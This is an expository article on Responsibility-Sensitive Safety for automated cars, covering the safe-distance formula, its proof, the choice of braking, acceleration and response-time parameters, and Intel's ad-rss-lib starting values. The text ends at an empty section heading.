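# Choosing the numbers in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety's safe-distance formulas

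## The longitudinal safe-distance formula and the numbers it takes

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving for automated vehicles that share the road with people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, which builds driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others but leaves courts and custom to work out what "reasonable" means. To make this precise enough for software, RSS puts five common-sense rules into mathematical form: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way unless others give it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. Mobileye's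 *RSS Explained* (2019) describes RSS as a separate layer from the AI-based software that makes the driving decisions. RSS defines which of those decisions are safe.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to guarantee that a car following its rules will not cause a collision, provided that everyone's braking, acceleration and reaction times stay within numerical limits, which somebody has to choose. This is weaker than a guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, which is impossible because other drivers can make a crash unavoidable. For example, a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot escape if they all close in, and the only way to be sure of never being in that position is not to drive.

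### From two stopping distances to one gap

In the simplest case, two cars drive forwards in a single lane, one behind the other. The rear car is the ego vehicle, the one whose behaviour the model checks. The front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car takes a moment to respond, at worst accelerating during that moment, and then brakes until it stops. The distance between the cars is safe if the rear car can do all this without hitting the front car.

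The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates as hard as possible during its response time while the car ahead brakes. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that the model has to allow some response time because no vehicle reacts instantly, and that it places almost no restriction on what the rear car does in that time.

The derivation uses only school mechanics. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed is v/2, so it covers a distance of v²/(2b).

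The front car starts at speed v_f and brakes at the rate a_max,brake. It comes to rest after v_f² / (2 a_max,brake).

The rear car starts at speed v_r. During the response time ρ it accelerates at a_max,accel and covers v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ². Its speed is then v_r + ρ a_max,accel. It brakes at a_min,brake and covers a further (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) before it stops.

To avoid a collision, the rear car's total must be no more than the front car's stopping distance plus the gap that separated them at the start. The smallest safe gap is therefore the difference between the two stopping distances:

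d = v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake)

The gap runs from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car. If the result is negative, which happens when the front car is much faster, the formula sets it to zero.

So far this compares only where the cars stop, but they must not touch before then either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a_min,brake is smaller than a_max,brake. If the two speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end, so checking those two moments is enough.

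Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, worked out what happens without that assumption. If the rear car has much better brakes than the front car, its calculated stopping point can be behind the front car's even though the two would collide while braking. For example, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1-second response time and then brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car brakes at only 4 m/s². The original formula gives a safe gap of 1.25 m, but the rear car gains 7.5 m on the front car before their speeds match. The paper's corrected formula also calculates this mid-braking distance and uses the larger of the two results.

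The flaw matters only if someone gives the rear car a higher braking rate than the front car. Usually the front car has the higher rate. In that case, a front car that brakes less hard than its assigned rate does no harm, because at every instant it is further ahead than it would be if it braked at that rate.

For that usual order, Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the result with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. They proved that cars which keep the distance and respond as RSS requires do not collide. They also proved that the distance is the smallest that works, since if the cars start any closer, some permitted sequence of accelerating and braking ends in a collision. Any caution in the distance therefore comes from the values chosen for the four numbers. Strauss and Mitsch note that earlier work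 on adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's distance automatically, used an equivalent formula.

### What the numbers mean

Hasuo separates the formula's quantities into two kinds. Positions and speeds describe the traffic and change constantly. The other four quantities are parameters that people set beforehand, considering traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle's specifications.

| Number | What it stands for | Effect of raising it |
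|---|---|---|
| Response time (ρ) | The longest time the rear car may take before it starts the required braking | Longer gap |
| Maximum acceleration (a_max,accel) | The strongest acceleration the model assumes for the rear car during the response time | Longer gap |
| Minimum braking (a_min,brake) | The weakest braking the rear car may apply once the response time is over | Shorter gap |
| Maximum braking (a_max,brake) | The strongest braking the rear car assumes of the car ahead | Longer gap |

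The names of the braking rates are easy to misread. Minimum braking is the least braking required of the rear car, and a higher value means that car may follow more closely. Maximum braking is a guess at how hard the front car can brake, since the rear car cannot inspect its brakes. If the front car brakes harder than the guess, the proof no longer applies.

Sources also disagree somewhat about what minimum braking measures. Hasuo describes it as the highest rate that is still comfortable, while Koopman and colleagues describe it as the least that the ego vehicle's brakes are capable of. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, a guide that applies RSS to crash types catalogued by the US road-safety agency, describes it as the minimum reasonable braking a human driver would likely use. A comfortable stop is quite different from the worst stop that worn brakes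 can manage, so two engineers could agree on the formula and still choose different values.

The values can also change with the car's surroundings. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a method for adapting an automated car's safety limits, keeps all the terms above but lets the parameters depend on context. It also adds following distance when the car cannot see well ahead. This extra distance grows with speed and is zero when visibility is perfect, which leaves the ordinary RSS distance.

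### A worked example

Suppose two cars are both travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The response time is 1 second, the maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², the minimum braking is 4 m/s² and the maximum braking is 8 m/s². These are round numbers for illustration, though the acceleration and braking rates match an example that Hasuo quotes.

During the response time the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another 60.5 m, so the car needs 81.5 m in all to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe gap is the difference, 56.5 m.

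Drivers usually think about following distance as a time gap, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the follower's speed. Here the gap is 2.8 seconds. According to *RSS Explained*, new drivers learn to leave 2 to 3 seconds, so these values put an automated car near the upper end of that range.

The 56.5 m has three parts. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, and the rear car does not accelerate during the response time, their braking distances cancel. The safe distance is then speed times response time, which is 20 m, or a time gap of 1 second. This is the distance the rear car travels before it starts braking. The rest comes from the example's more pessimistic assumptions. Letting the front car brake twice as hard as the rear car adds 25 m, and letting the rear car accelerate during the response time adds the last 11.5 m.

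Changing one number at a time, with both cars still at 20 m/s, gives a sense of how much each of them matters:

| Change to the example | Safe gap | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| Response time of 0.5 s instead of 1 s | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| No acceleration instead of 2 m/s² | 45.0 m | 2.3 s |
| Minimum braking of 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 36.3 m | 1.8 s |
| Maximum braking of 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 48.2 m | 2.4 s |
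| Maximum braking without any limit | 81.5 m | 4.1 s |

The last row is for a front car that stops instantly. None of the other changes is extreme, yet they move the safe distance by as much as 20 m.

With the original values, the time gap also grows with speed, from about 2.3 seconds at 10 m/s to 3.4 seconds at 30 m/s, because braking distances grow with the square of the speed. A rule of thumb with a fixed number of seconds matches the formula only in the special case above.

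The time gap differs from time-to-collision, which is the distance between the cars divided by the difference in their speeds. Automatic emergency braking systems typically act on time-to-collision. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2019) shows why it is a poor measure of safe following. If the rear car travels at 10 m/s and the front car at 9.99 m/s, a system that acts when the time-to-collision falls to 2 seconds will do nothing until the cars are 2 cm apart. Time-to-collision assumes that both cars keep their current speeds, whereas RSS allows for the front car braking now. With the values of the example, RSS would require a distance of nearly 23 m.

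### Dangerous situations and the proper response

In RSS, a single-lane situation is "dangerous" whenever the gap is smaller than the safe distance. The term is technical and does not mean that a crash is near. With the example's values, a car cruising 50 m behind another at 72 km/h is in a dangerous situation even if neither driver is braking.

The proper response is what a car must do once the situation becomes dangerous. During the response time ρ, which starts at that moment, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a_max,accel. It must then brake at a rate of at least a_min,brake until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and is still too close, it may not set off. The formula assumes these same movements, so a car that starts its response at the safe distance has just enough room to complete it.

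The front car is also obliged not to brake harder than a_max,brake until the distance is safe again. The value the rear car assumes is therefore also a limit on the front car.

The response is often mild in practice. Suppose the rear car in the 50 m case holds its speed for the one-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car continues at 20 m/s. After a quarter of a second of braking, the rear car has slowed to 19 m/s, the safe distance for that speed is about 50 m, and the situation is no longer dangerous. If the front car instead brakes to a halt, the rear car has to keep braking too. Hasuo notes that proper responses can be harsh on comfort and fuel consumption.

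*Vision Zero*, by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, proposes gentler braking for cars with human drivers, who might not welcome a sudden jolt. It treats "accelerate, then brake at a constant rate" as one possible braking profile and offers another in which the braking builds up gradually to a_min,brake. The guarantee carries over as long as the safe-distance formula matches the new profile.

On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if the longitudinal and lateral distances are both below their safe values. If a short longitudinal distance were enough, two cars driving side by side would each have to brake for the other, and traffic would come to a halt. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) still uses this double condition for cars that hand some of their computing to remote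 machines. The response depends on which distance became unsafe last. When a car closes in on another in its own lane, the lateral distance was already unsafe, so the car has to brake. If two cars are level with each other and one drifts towards the other, the lateral distance became unsafe last, so the drifting car has to stop moving sideways.

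## Mobileye's 2017 theorem, which leaves the values open

The safe distance deals with one emergency at a time, but the gap to the car ahead shrinks and recovers repeatedly during a drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a guarantee for the whole drive, and they did not think test driving could provide one. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and they expect society to demand that machines do a thousand times better. Showing this on the road would take roughly 30 billion miles, and any change to the software that plans the car's movements would restart the count. A proof avoids this because it covers every car that follows the rule, however its software works.

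### The proof by induction

A proof by induction shows that a claim holds at a starting point and that whenever it holds at one step, it also holds at the next. Here the steps are moments in the rear car's journey, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on. The claim is that the situation is not dangerous at any of these moments and that the rear car does not hit the front car between one moment and the next.

The first moment, t₁, is when the rear car sets off. The proper response forbids a stationary car from starting while it is too close to the car ahead, so the situation at t₁ is not dangerous. The rear car has not moved yet, so it cannot have run into anything.

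Now suppose the claim holds up to some moment t_i. If the situation never becomes dangerous again, there is no collision, because the gap must fall below the safe distance before it reaches zero. Otherwise, the situation first becomes dangerous again at some moment t_b, and the rear car begins the proper response. The gap has only just reached the safe distance, which by definition leaves enough room for the response time and the braking that follows. The rear car therefore avoids a collision until t_e, when either the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

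If the gap is safe, t_e becomes the next step in the chain. If the car has stopped, the next step is the moment it sets off again, which it may do only once the gap is safe. The claim holds at the next step in both cases, and the same reasoning applies from there.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules with this inductive argument in mind. They worried about "butterfly effects", in which a harmless-looking action leads much later to an accident that is the car's own fault. A rule that permits such effects is very hard to check. With induction, a car at a safe distance does not need to consider how it got there or look far ahead. Hasuo describes this as reducing future safety to a condition the car can check now.

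The argument also works in traffic because it treats cars in pairs. Each nearby car may put an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and the ego vehicle obeys the lowest limit. This would fail if RSS also required a front car to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind, because a car in the middle of a queue could then have to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time.

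### What the proof assumes

The single-lane result depends on several conditions:

- The front car never brakes harder than a_max,brake and never drives or rolls backwards.
- The rear car makes the proper response, within the limits set by ρ, a_max,accel and a_min,brake.
- Minimum braking is lower than maximum braking, which rules out the mid-braking collisions that the formula can miss.
- Both cars stay in the lane, so no third car can suddenly appear in the gap.
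- The rear car's measurements are right and its equipment works.

The last condition follows from the paper's scope. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish functional safety, which concerns broken hardware and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether a car makes safe decisions when everything works. The theorem is about nominal safety, and the paper deals with sensing errors separately.

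A second, similar proof shows that on roads with several lanes, no cars collide if all of them respond properly. The paper calls this outcome "utopia". This result requires much more of other drivers than the single-lane result, in which the front car only has to keep to its braking limit and not reverse.

Koopman and colleagues list ways ordinary bad luck can break the conditions. A boulder could fall onto the road and stop the front car faster than any brakes would. The rear car's brakes could overheat halfway through an emergency stop. The front car could swerve out of the lane and reveal a much slower car close ahead. Hasuo excludes a more fanciful case, a comet that strikes the front car and halts it at once, because nobody would hold the rear car responsible. That exclusion concerns who would be at fault, whereas Koopman and colleagues want to know when a collision can still happen.

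### The machine-checked proof

The 2017 proof is written for human readers. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) points out that the original paper had no machine-readable model, and that earlier researchers had difficulty checking RSS with fully automatic "one button" tools. Hasuo warned that mistakes in handwritten proofs become more likely as driving scenarios get more complicated, and recommended theorem provers that let a person guide the proof.

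Strauss and Mitsch did this with KeYmaera X, modeling the two cars as a program that runs in a loop. On each pass, the program compares the gap with the safe distance. If the gap is safe, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits. If it is too short, the rear car must brake at a_min,brake or harder. The cars then move for at most ρ before the next check, so the response time ρ is the longest interval between checks in this model.

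The proof depends on showing that the rear car would still stop behind the front car if the rear car began braking at its minimum rate and the front car at its maximum rate. Strauss and Mitsch prove that if this is true before a pass of the loop, it is true afterwards, whatever the cars' accelerations. An algorithm can in principle settle the resulting inequalities without help, but in practice the calculation was too large, so they broke it into smaller steps by hand.

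The constraints on the numbers are few:

- 0 < a_min,brake < a_max,brake
- a_max,accel > 0
- ρ > 0

The cars must also start at a safe distance and must not reverse. Strauss and Mitsch proved a similar result for two cars driving towards each other. They left sideways movement for later work, because a car can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping in between, and their method does not carry over easily.

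The four parameters remain symbols throughout the proof, so the result covers every set of values that meets the constraints but gives no basis for choosing one set over another. To see what particular values do, Strauss and Mitsch generated Python code from their model and ran simulations. In one, two cars accelerate towards each other and then brake. They stop much closer together with a response time of 1 second than with one of 6 seconds. Strauss and Mitsch recommend such simulations as a way to select parameters once the proof is complete.

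### Soundness against usefulness

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss the choice of values briefly in Remark 2, directly after the single-lane proof. They say the parameters control a tradeoff between soundness and usefulness. Soundness is how rarely real road users break the model's assumptions, and usefulness is whether a car that obeys the model can still drive in ordinary traffic.

The paper's example is maximum braking. If engineers set the value very high, few cars will ever exceed it and the model becomes more sound, but the safe distance grows and the car drives very defensively. With no limit at all, the last term of the formula disappears, and the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. With the earlier example's other values, the safe gap at 30 m/s (108 km/h) would then be 159 m instead of about 103 m. According to the paper, this does not allow a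 normal flow of traffic.

For the other three numbers too, the values that are easiest for the rear car to comply with give the longest gaps. Making the assumptions safer to rely on therefore takes up more road space, so no set of values is best in both respects.

The remark concludes that regulation should set reasonable values, because they determine what a driver, human or robotic, may assume about other road users. The values can differ between drivers. A robotic car is expected to respond faster and brake more effectively than a person, so it could have a shorter response time and a higher minimum braking. Wet or icy roads could also have their own values. The paper's introduction urges developers and regulators to begin this discussion early.

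The paper's introduction also uses "sound" in another sense, calling an interpretation of the law sound if it agrees with how people interpret the law. A rule can be sound in one sense but not the other. A rule that makes a car leave room for every driver ahead to stop instantly relies on an assumption that nobody can break, but few people would call a driver careless for leaving less room.

### The duty of care

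In Remark 2, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving would be impossible if drivers had to allow for the most extreme thing anyone else might do. Human drivers instead make reasonable assumptions about the worst case, and the paper calls such a set of assumptions an "interpretation" of the legal duty of care. RSS is one of these interpretations, and its parameters specify how bad the reasonable worst case is.

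An interpretation can also be too strict. A driver who thinks that being careful means never affecting anyone else would change lanes only into a gap so large that no other car had to adjust its speed. The 2017 paper treats this interpretation as valid but useless, because in most societies it would block traffic.

Common driving practice does not always settle what is legally reasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on the legal duties of AI developers, recounts a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, yet the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a record of how closely drivers follow each other would be evidence of custom, but a court could still find the custom careless.

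According to Hasuo, an RSS rule needs a proof that obeying it prevents collisions, which can be fully rigorous, and an argument that a car obeying it is behaving responsibly, in the sense of the five common-sense principles. Hasuo says this argument is not a theorem, because nobody has formally defined the principles. The step from the formulas to the duty of care therefore remains informal.

Mobileye's guide to the US road-safety agency's crash types covers 37 scenarios, which together represent about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes. Where several road users interact, it assigns responsibility to whoever failed to make the proper response. The guide leaves the parameter values to discussions among industry and automotive standards bodies, with regulators likely to act as facilitators. This is a looser arrangement than the regulation the 2017 paper proposed. The engineering standards body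 IEEE and the United Nations have since worked on parts of the problem.

The missing values affect who is to blame. In the earlier example, two cars travel at 20 m/s with a gap of 56.5 m. The front car brakes at 9 m/s² and stops after about 22 m. The rear car accelerates for a second, as the rules permit, then brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the front car. If the maximum braking value is 8 m/s², the front car broke its limit and is responsible. If the value is 9 m/s², the same braking is within the limit, but the safe gap would have been about 59 m, so the rear car is responsible because it was following too closely.

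The guide does give some numbers for pedestrians. For a person standing on a residential street, it assumes a half-second delay and a maximum reasonable acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², which gives a safe distance of 50 cm. A footnote estimates the sprinter Usain Bolt's acceleration at 3.09 m/s², and using that figure for both acceleration and braking would give 77 cm. The guide's value therefore excludes a movement that at least one person can make, because the guide considers it unreasonable to expect.

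It also describes a case in which strict assumptions would make a car drive too defensively, in Mobileye's view. The car passes a row of parked cars, and a child could run out from between them at 10 km/h. To rule out any collision, the car would have to drive at less than 1 m/s, which is slower than walking pace. The guide therefore introduces a different test for hidden pedestrians. The car must keep to a reasonable speed, whose limit is another parameter. Once the child comes into view, the car must not accelerate during the response time and must brake until it stops or hits the child. If its average speed from that point on is also lower than the child's, the car is not responsible for a collision.

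### Four readings of minimum braking

The 2017 paper treats minimum braking as a duty, which makes a fourth reading alongside the human, comfortable and worst-case values:

| Source | What minimum braking means |
|---|---|
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | A duty to brake at least this hard |
| Mobileye's guide | The minimum reasonable braking that a human driver is likely to use |
| Hasuo | The hardest braking that is still comfortable |
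| Koopman and colleagues | The least braking that the ego vehicle is capable of |

An engineer would look for each value in a different place, depending on what it represents. A value that represents a duty would come from a regulator or some other authority. Likely human braking would come from recordings of drivers, a comfort limit from trials with passengers, and the car's capability from tests with worn brakes or little tread on its tyres.

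Suppose the comfortable limit is 4 m/s², as in the earlier example, drivers in this situation are likely to brake at 5 m/s² or more, and the car can always manage 7 m/s² on a dry road. The last two figures are only illustrative. With the other values as before, the safe gap at 20 m/s is 56.5 m for the comfortable limit, 44.4 m for drivers' likely braking and 30.6 m for the car's capability. The corresponding time gaps range from 2.8 to 1.5 seconds.

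The order of the readings by gap length can also change. If the brakes are so worn or wet that the car can manage only 2 m/s², the capability reading gives the longest gap, 117 m. The car could not then brake as hard as the comfortable value requires.

The readings also differ in how they explain a car braking less than the value. If the value is a duty, the car has failed to make the proper response. If it is meant to be the least braking the car is capable of, somebody measured the brakes wrongly or missed a fault. If it describes a typical driver, the driver was unusual. Hasuo's comfortable value leaves the most braking in reserve, because a car in good condition can usually brake harder than is comfortable when something goes wrong. Setting the value by the car's capability gives up that reserve so that the car can follow more closely.

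Interpreting minimum braking as a human driver's value fits awkwardly with Remark 2, which allows a higher value for robotic cars because they can brake more effectively than a typical person. If the value always describes a human driver, an automated car's better braking would not shorten its safe distance. A regulator might still want this, so that automated cars do not follow more closely than other drivers expect.

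### A conditional theorem

The RSS theorem proves that the rear car will not hit the front car if the cars stay within the four numbers. Calling an actual gap "safe" also requires claiming that the numbers fit the actual cars and drivers, which is not part of the theorem.

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which extends RSS proofs to junctions, splits the claim that an automated car is safe into the same two parts. It focuses its proof effort on one of them, a lemma about conditional safety. The other part may be too strong, and if it is false, the safety proof loses some of its value.

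Values can meet every constraint in the machine-checked proof and still give a gap that hardly anyone would call safe on a road. An extreme example is a response time of 0.1 seconds, maximum acceleration of 0.1 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 4.1 m/s². For two cars at 20 m/s, the formula then gives a safe gap of about 3.3 m. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it a little over a second later, even if it responds exactly as required. The theorem remains true because the front car exceeded its braking limit.

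Whether a set of values is acceptable depends on what sort of claim each value makes. Some claims are facts about the ego vehicle, some are predictions about other people, and some are duties. Most of the numbers involve more than one of these:

| Number | Fact about the ego vehicle | Prediction about others | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | How long its sensors, computers and brakes take | None | Start braking within this time |
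| Maximum acceleration | What its motor can do, or what its software permits | None | Accelerate no harder while responding |
| Minimum braking | What its brakes can deliver | None, unless the value describes a typical human driver | Brake at least this hard |
| Maximum braking | None | How hard the car ahead might brake | The car ahead must brake no harder |

Facts about the ego vehicle are the easiest to establish, because its manufacturer can measure them. Engineers can also set some of them by design. If the software prevents the car from accelerating at more than 1 m/s² when close to another car, then 1 m/s² is the correct maximum acceleration.

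Predictions about others are harder. Koopman and colleagues say that most vehicles are not designed to brake at more than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but that this limit probably does not hold for every vehicle on public roads. Some owners, for example, fit better brakes and tyres. A survey might show that one driver in ten thousand brakes harder than some value, but not whether that is few enough. Choosing the value therefore brings back the statistics that the theorem was meant to avoid. Koopman and colleagues object to setting a "worst case" that is only probably the worst, which they say "simply buries the problem".

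A duty still holds when a car breaches it by braking too hard, whereas a prediction that the car would brake more gently would have failed. This difference matters when checking RSS by computer. Shea-Blymyer (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argues that the logics engineers normally use for autonomous systems are unsuitable for obligations. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), an extended version, explains that in those logics whatever is necessarily true is true, whereas people often fail to do what they ought to do. When Shea-Blymyer expressed RSS rules in a logic designed for obligations, some undesirable consequences followed from them.

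The formula for two cars driving towards each other in the same lane gives each car its own minimum braking, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the car on the wrong side should brake harder than the car in its proper lane. Suppose both travel at 15 m/s, with the usual response time and acceleration, and the car on the wrong side must brake at 4 m/s² and the other at 3 m/s². The safe distance between them is about 116 m. Swapping the two braking values leaves that distance unchanged, so the choice of which car brakes harder rests almost entirely on the view that the car in the wrong lane has a greater duty to prevent a crash.

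Assigning duties in advance can also give odd results. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the case of a vehicle that helps other road users by departing from its proper response. The departure could still count against the vehicle under RSS.

### The reply

Defenders of RSS can accept that the theorem is conditional and still argue that the formulas are useful, partly because they make their assumptions explicit. The rule of keeping two seconds behind the car ahead also depends on assumptions about reaction times and brakes, but it does not state them. In RSS, the assumptions are four numbers that anyone can read and dispute. After a crash, investigators can compare the recorded movements with each number and find out which condition failed. Hasuo adds that this could help manufacturers, because the limits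 of their liability are currently unclear.

The formulas also determine how much one assumption must change to offset a change in another. In the 20 m/s example, suppose a faster computer cuts the response time from 1 second to 0.5 seconds, and engineers keep the gap at 56.5 m. They could then lower minimum braking from 4 to about 3.1 m/s², which would make the required stops gentler. Or they could leave it at 4 and raise maximum braking from 8 to about 22.5 m/s², far more than the 1 g that most vehicles are designed for. People may still disagree about which of these is the better use of the faster computer.

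Some combinations of values make the rules impossible to follow. If three cars in a queue are all too close together, the middle car has to brake at a_min,brake or harder because of the car ahead, and at no more than a_max,brake because of the car behind. It could not do both if minimum braking were 9 m/s² and maximum braking 8 m/s². In practice, this limits the suggestion in Remark 2 that robotic cars could have a higher minimum braking. Checking that the minimum does not exceed the maximum is useful but weak, since the values that gave a 3.3 m gap pass.

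Manufacturers cannot simply choose values separately, because every car in the queue is both a rear car and a front car. If one company assumes that no car brakes harder than 6 m/s², while another lets its cars brake at 8 m/s², their cars can collide even if each company has a correct proof for its own rules. For the theorem to apply to both, the front car's braking limit must be no higher than the limit assumed for it by the rear car's maker. If the companies agree on new values, they do not have to prove the theorem again, because the proof does not depend on specific values.

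## Intel's open-source library and its starting values

A program that calculates a gap in metres needs actual values for the four numbers, which a proof can leave as symbols. Intel, the chipmaker that bought Mobileye in 2017, therefore had to suggest some when it published *ad-rss-lib*, an open-source C++ version of RSS. The library takes a list of the road users around the ego vehicle, checks each one separately and returns limits on the ego vehicle's acceleration. It works with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and Baidu uses it in Apollo, its self-driving platform. The library does not include RSS's evasive manoeuvres or its rules for poor visibility.

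As Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* explains, the user supplies the values, so the library itself does not have to change when they do. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* offers a set to begin with, which it describes as conservative and open to discussion:

| Number | Starting value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Response time, ego vehicle | 1 s | An automated car should respond much faster than a person |
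| Response time, other vehicles | 2 s | A common-sense figure for human drivers |
| Maximum acceleration | 3.5 m/s² | Standard cars reach 3.4 to 7 m/s² at low speed |
| Minimum braking | 4 m/s² | A rule of thumb in German driving schools |
| Maximum braking | 8 m/s² | The same rule of thumb |
| Minimum braking for a car in its correct lane that meets an oncoming car | 3 m/s² | No separate reason |

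The library treats every other vehicle as driven by a person, because there may be no way to detect whether it is. When the ego vehicle follows another car, the safe distance depends on the ego vehicle's own response time of 1 second. The 2-second response time applies when another car follows the ego vehicle, but if that car gets too close, it is the one expected to brake, and the library requires no braking from the ego vehicle. The longer response time therefore affects the ego vehicle mainly in other situations, such as at junctions and in oncoming traffic.

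Intel wants minimum braking to stay within the range of normal human driving, and it uses the same acceleration and braking values for the ego vehicle as for everyone else. The ego vehicle therefore gets a shorter response time than a human driver but no advantage in braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would have allowed it both advantages.

The braking value of 3 m/s² for a car in its correct lane reflects the view that the car on the wrong side should brake harder. If the ego vehicle is in its correct lane and both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, Intel's values give a safe distance of about 155 m. If both cars had to brake at 4 m/s², the distance would be about 143 m, so the lower value adds 12 or 13 m.

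### Gaps at 50 and 90 km/h

For two cars travelling one behind the other at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the starting values give a safe gap of about 41 m. At 90 km/h (25 m/s), the gap is about 89 m. Each gap has the same three parts as in the earlier worked example:

| Part of the gap | At 50 km/h | At 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in the response time at a steady speed | 14 m | 25 m |
| Extra distance because the rear car brakes half as hard as the front car | 12 m | 39 m |
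| Extra distance because the rear car accelerates before braking | 15 m | 25 m |
| Total | 41 m | 89 m |

Intel compares the formula with the German custom of leaving a distance in metres equal to half the speed in km/h. This gives 25 m at 50 km/h and 45 m at 90 km/h, a time gap of 1.8 seconds at any speed. Intel's values give time gaps of 3.0 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.6 seconds at 90 km/h, where the distance is nearly twice the customary one. Other drivers would often have room to move into the gap. Intel concludes that the parameters may need some adjustment to allow reasonable driving.

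However, the German rule does not cover the worst case either, at least on Intel's figures. If a human driver follows at 25 m in the city, takes 2 seconds to respond and does not accelerate during that time, they would still have to brake at more than 10 m/s² to avoid hitting a car that brakes at 8 m/s². Drivers who keep to the rule are relying on the car ahead not to brake that hard, or on noticing the danger sooner. The formula allows for neither, which accounts for some of the difference between 25 m and 41 m.

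Raising only the minimum braking value, from 4 to about 7.1 m/s², would make the formula agree with the German rule at both speeds. But Intel's reason for choosing 4 m/s² would no longer apply, because 7.1 m/s² is close to the emergency braking assumed for the front car in the model.

### Sensitivity to braking and acceleration

The gap responds very differently to changes in the three rates. Differentiating the safe-distance formula gives the change in the gap per unit change in each rate:

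- Minimum braking: −(v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake²)
- Maximum braking: v_f² / (2 a_max,brake²)
- Maximum acceleration: ½ρ² + ρ(v_r + ρ a_max,accel) / a_min,brake

At 90 km/h with the starting values, the slopes are about −25, +5 and +8 m per m/s². A slope is exact only for very small changes, and the formula curves a good deal, so changes of a full 1 m/s² give somewhat different results:

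| Number | Slope at the starting value | Raise by 1 m/s² | Lower by 1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum braking (4 m/s²) | −25.4 m | −20.3 m | +33.8 m |
| Maximum braking (8 m/s²) | +4.9 m | +4.3 m | −5.6 m |
| Maximum acceleration (3.5 m/s²) | +7.6 m | +7.8 m | −7.5 m |

The safe distance is most sensitive to minimum braking because the rear car brakes from a higher speed than the front car, and at half the rate. Sensitivity to a braking rate is inversely proportional to the square of that rate, so halving the rate alone makes the distance four times as sensitive. The rear car's higher speed accounts for the rest of the difference.

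The table also shows that setting minimum braking too low changes the gap more than setting it too high by the same amount. If the right value is 4 m/s², setting it at 5 makes the gap 20 m too short, while setting it at 3 makes the gap 34 m too long. Yet the evidence for 4 m/s² is a driving-school rule of thumb, and the *Parameter Discussion* cites no measurements of drivers or brakes to support it.

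### A front car that brakes at 12 m/s²

Intel says that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², which is 50% more than the maximum braking value it suggests. This is also above the 1 g (9.8 m/s²) that Koopman and colleagues treat as a design limit for most vehicles. If maximum braking is set to 12 m/s² and the other values stay the same, the safe gap grows from 41 to 45 m at 50 km/h, and from 89 to 102 m at 90 km/h. A gap of 102 m at 90 km/h is 4.1 seconds.

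The shorter gap can fail if the front car does brake at 12 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 90 km/h, the front car stops in 26 m. If the rear car is 89 m behind, accelerates during its one-second response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 37 km/h. But this combines the worst permitted behaviour of both cars. If the rear car holds its speed during the response time, it stops with 12 m to spare. Even if it accelerates, it avoids the collision by braking at 4.6 m/s² or more, which most cars can easily do on a dry road.

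The low minimum braking value therefore leaves some room for error in the maximum. An engineer might reasonably rely on this margin, although the theorem's proof does not use it.

Another option is to keep 8 m/s² as a legal limit on the front car's braking. Intel doubts that it is possible or acceptable to forbid drivers from braking as hard as their cars can. Suppose a child runs out in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 12 m/s², the car stops in 8 m. A car limited to 8 m/s² is still moving at about 29 km/h after the same distance. The limit would protect a driver following close behind but put the child at greater risk.

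### Why the assumed acceleration costs so much

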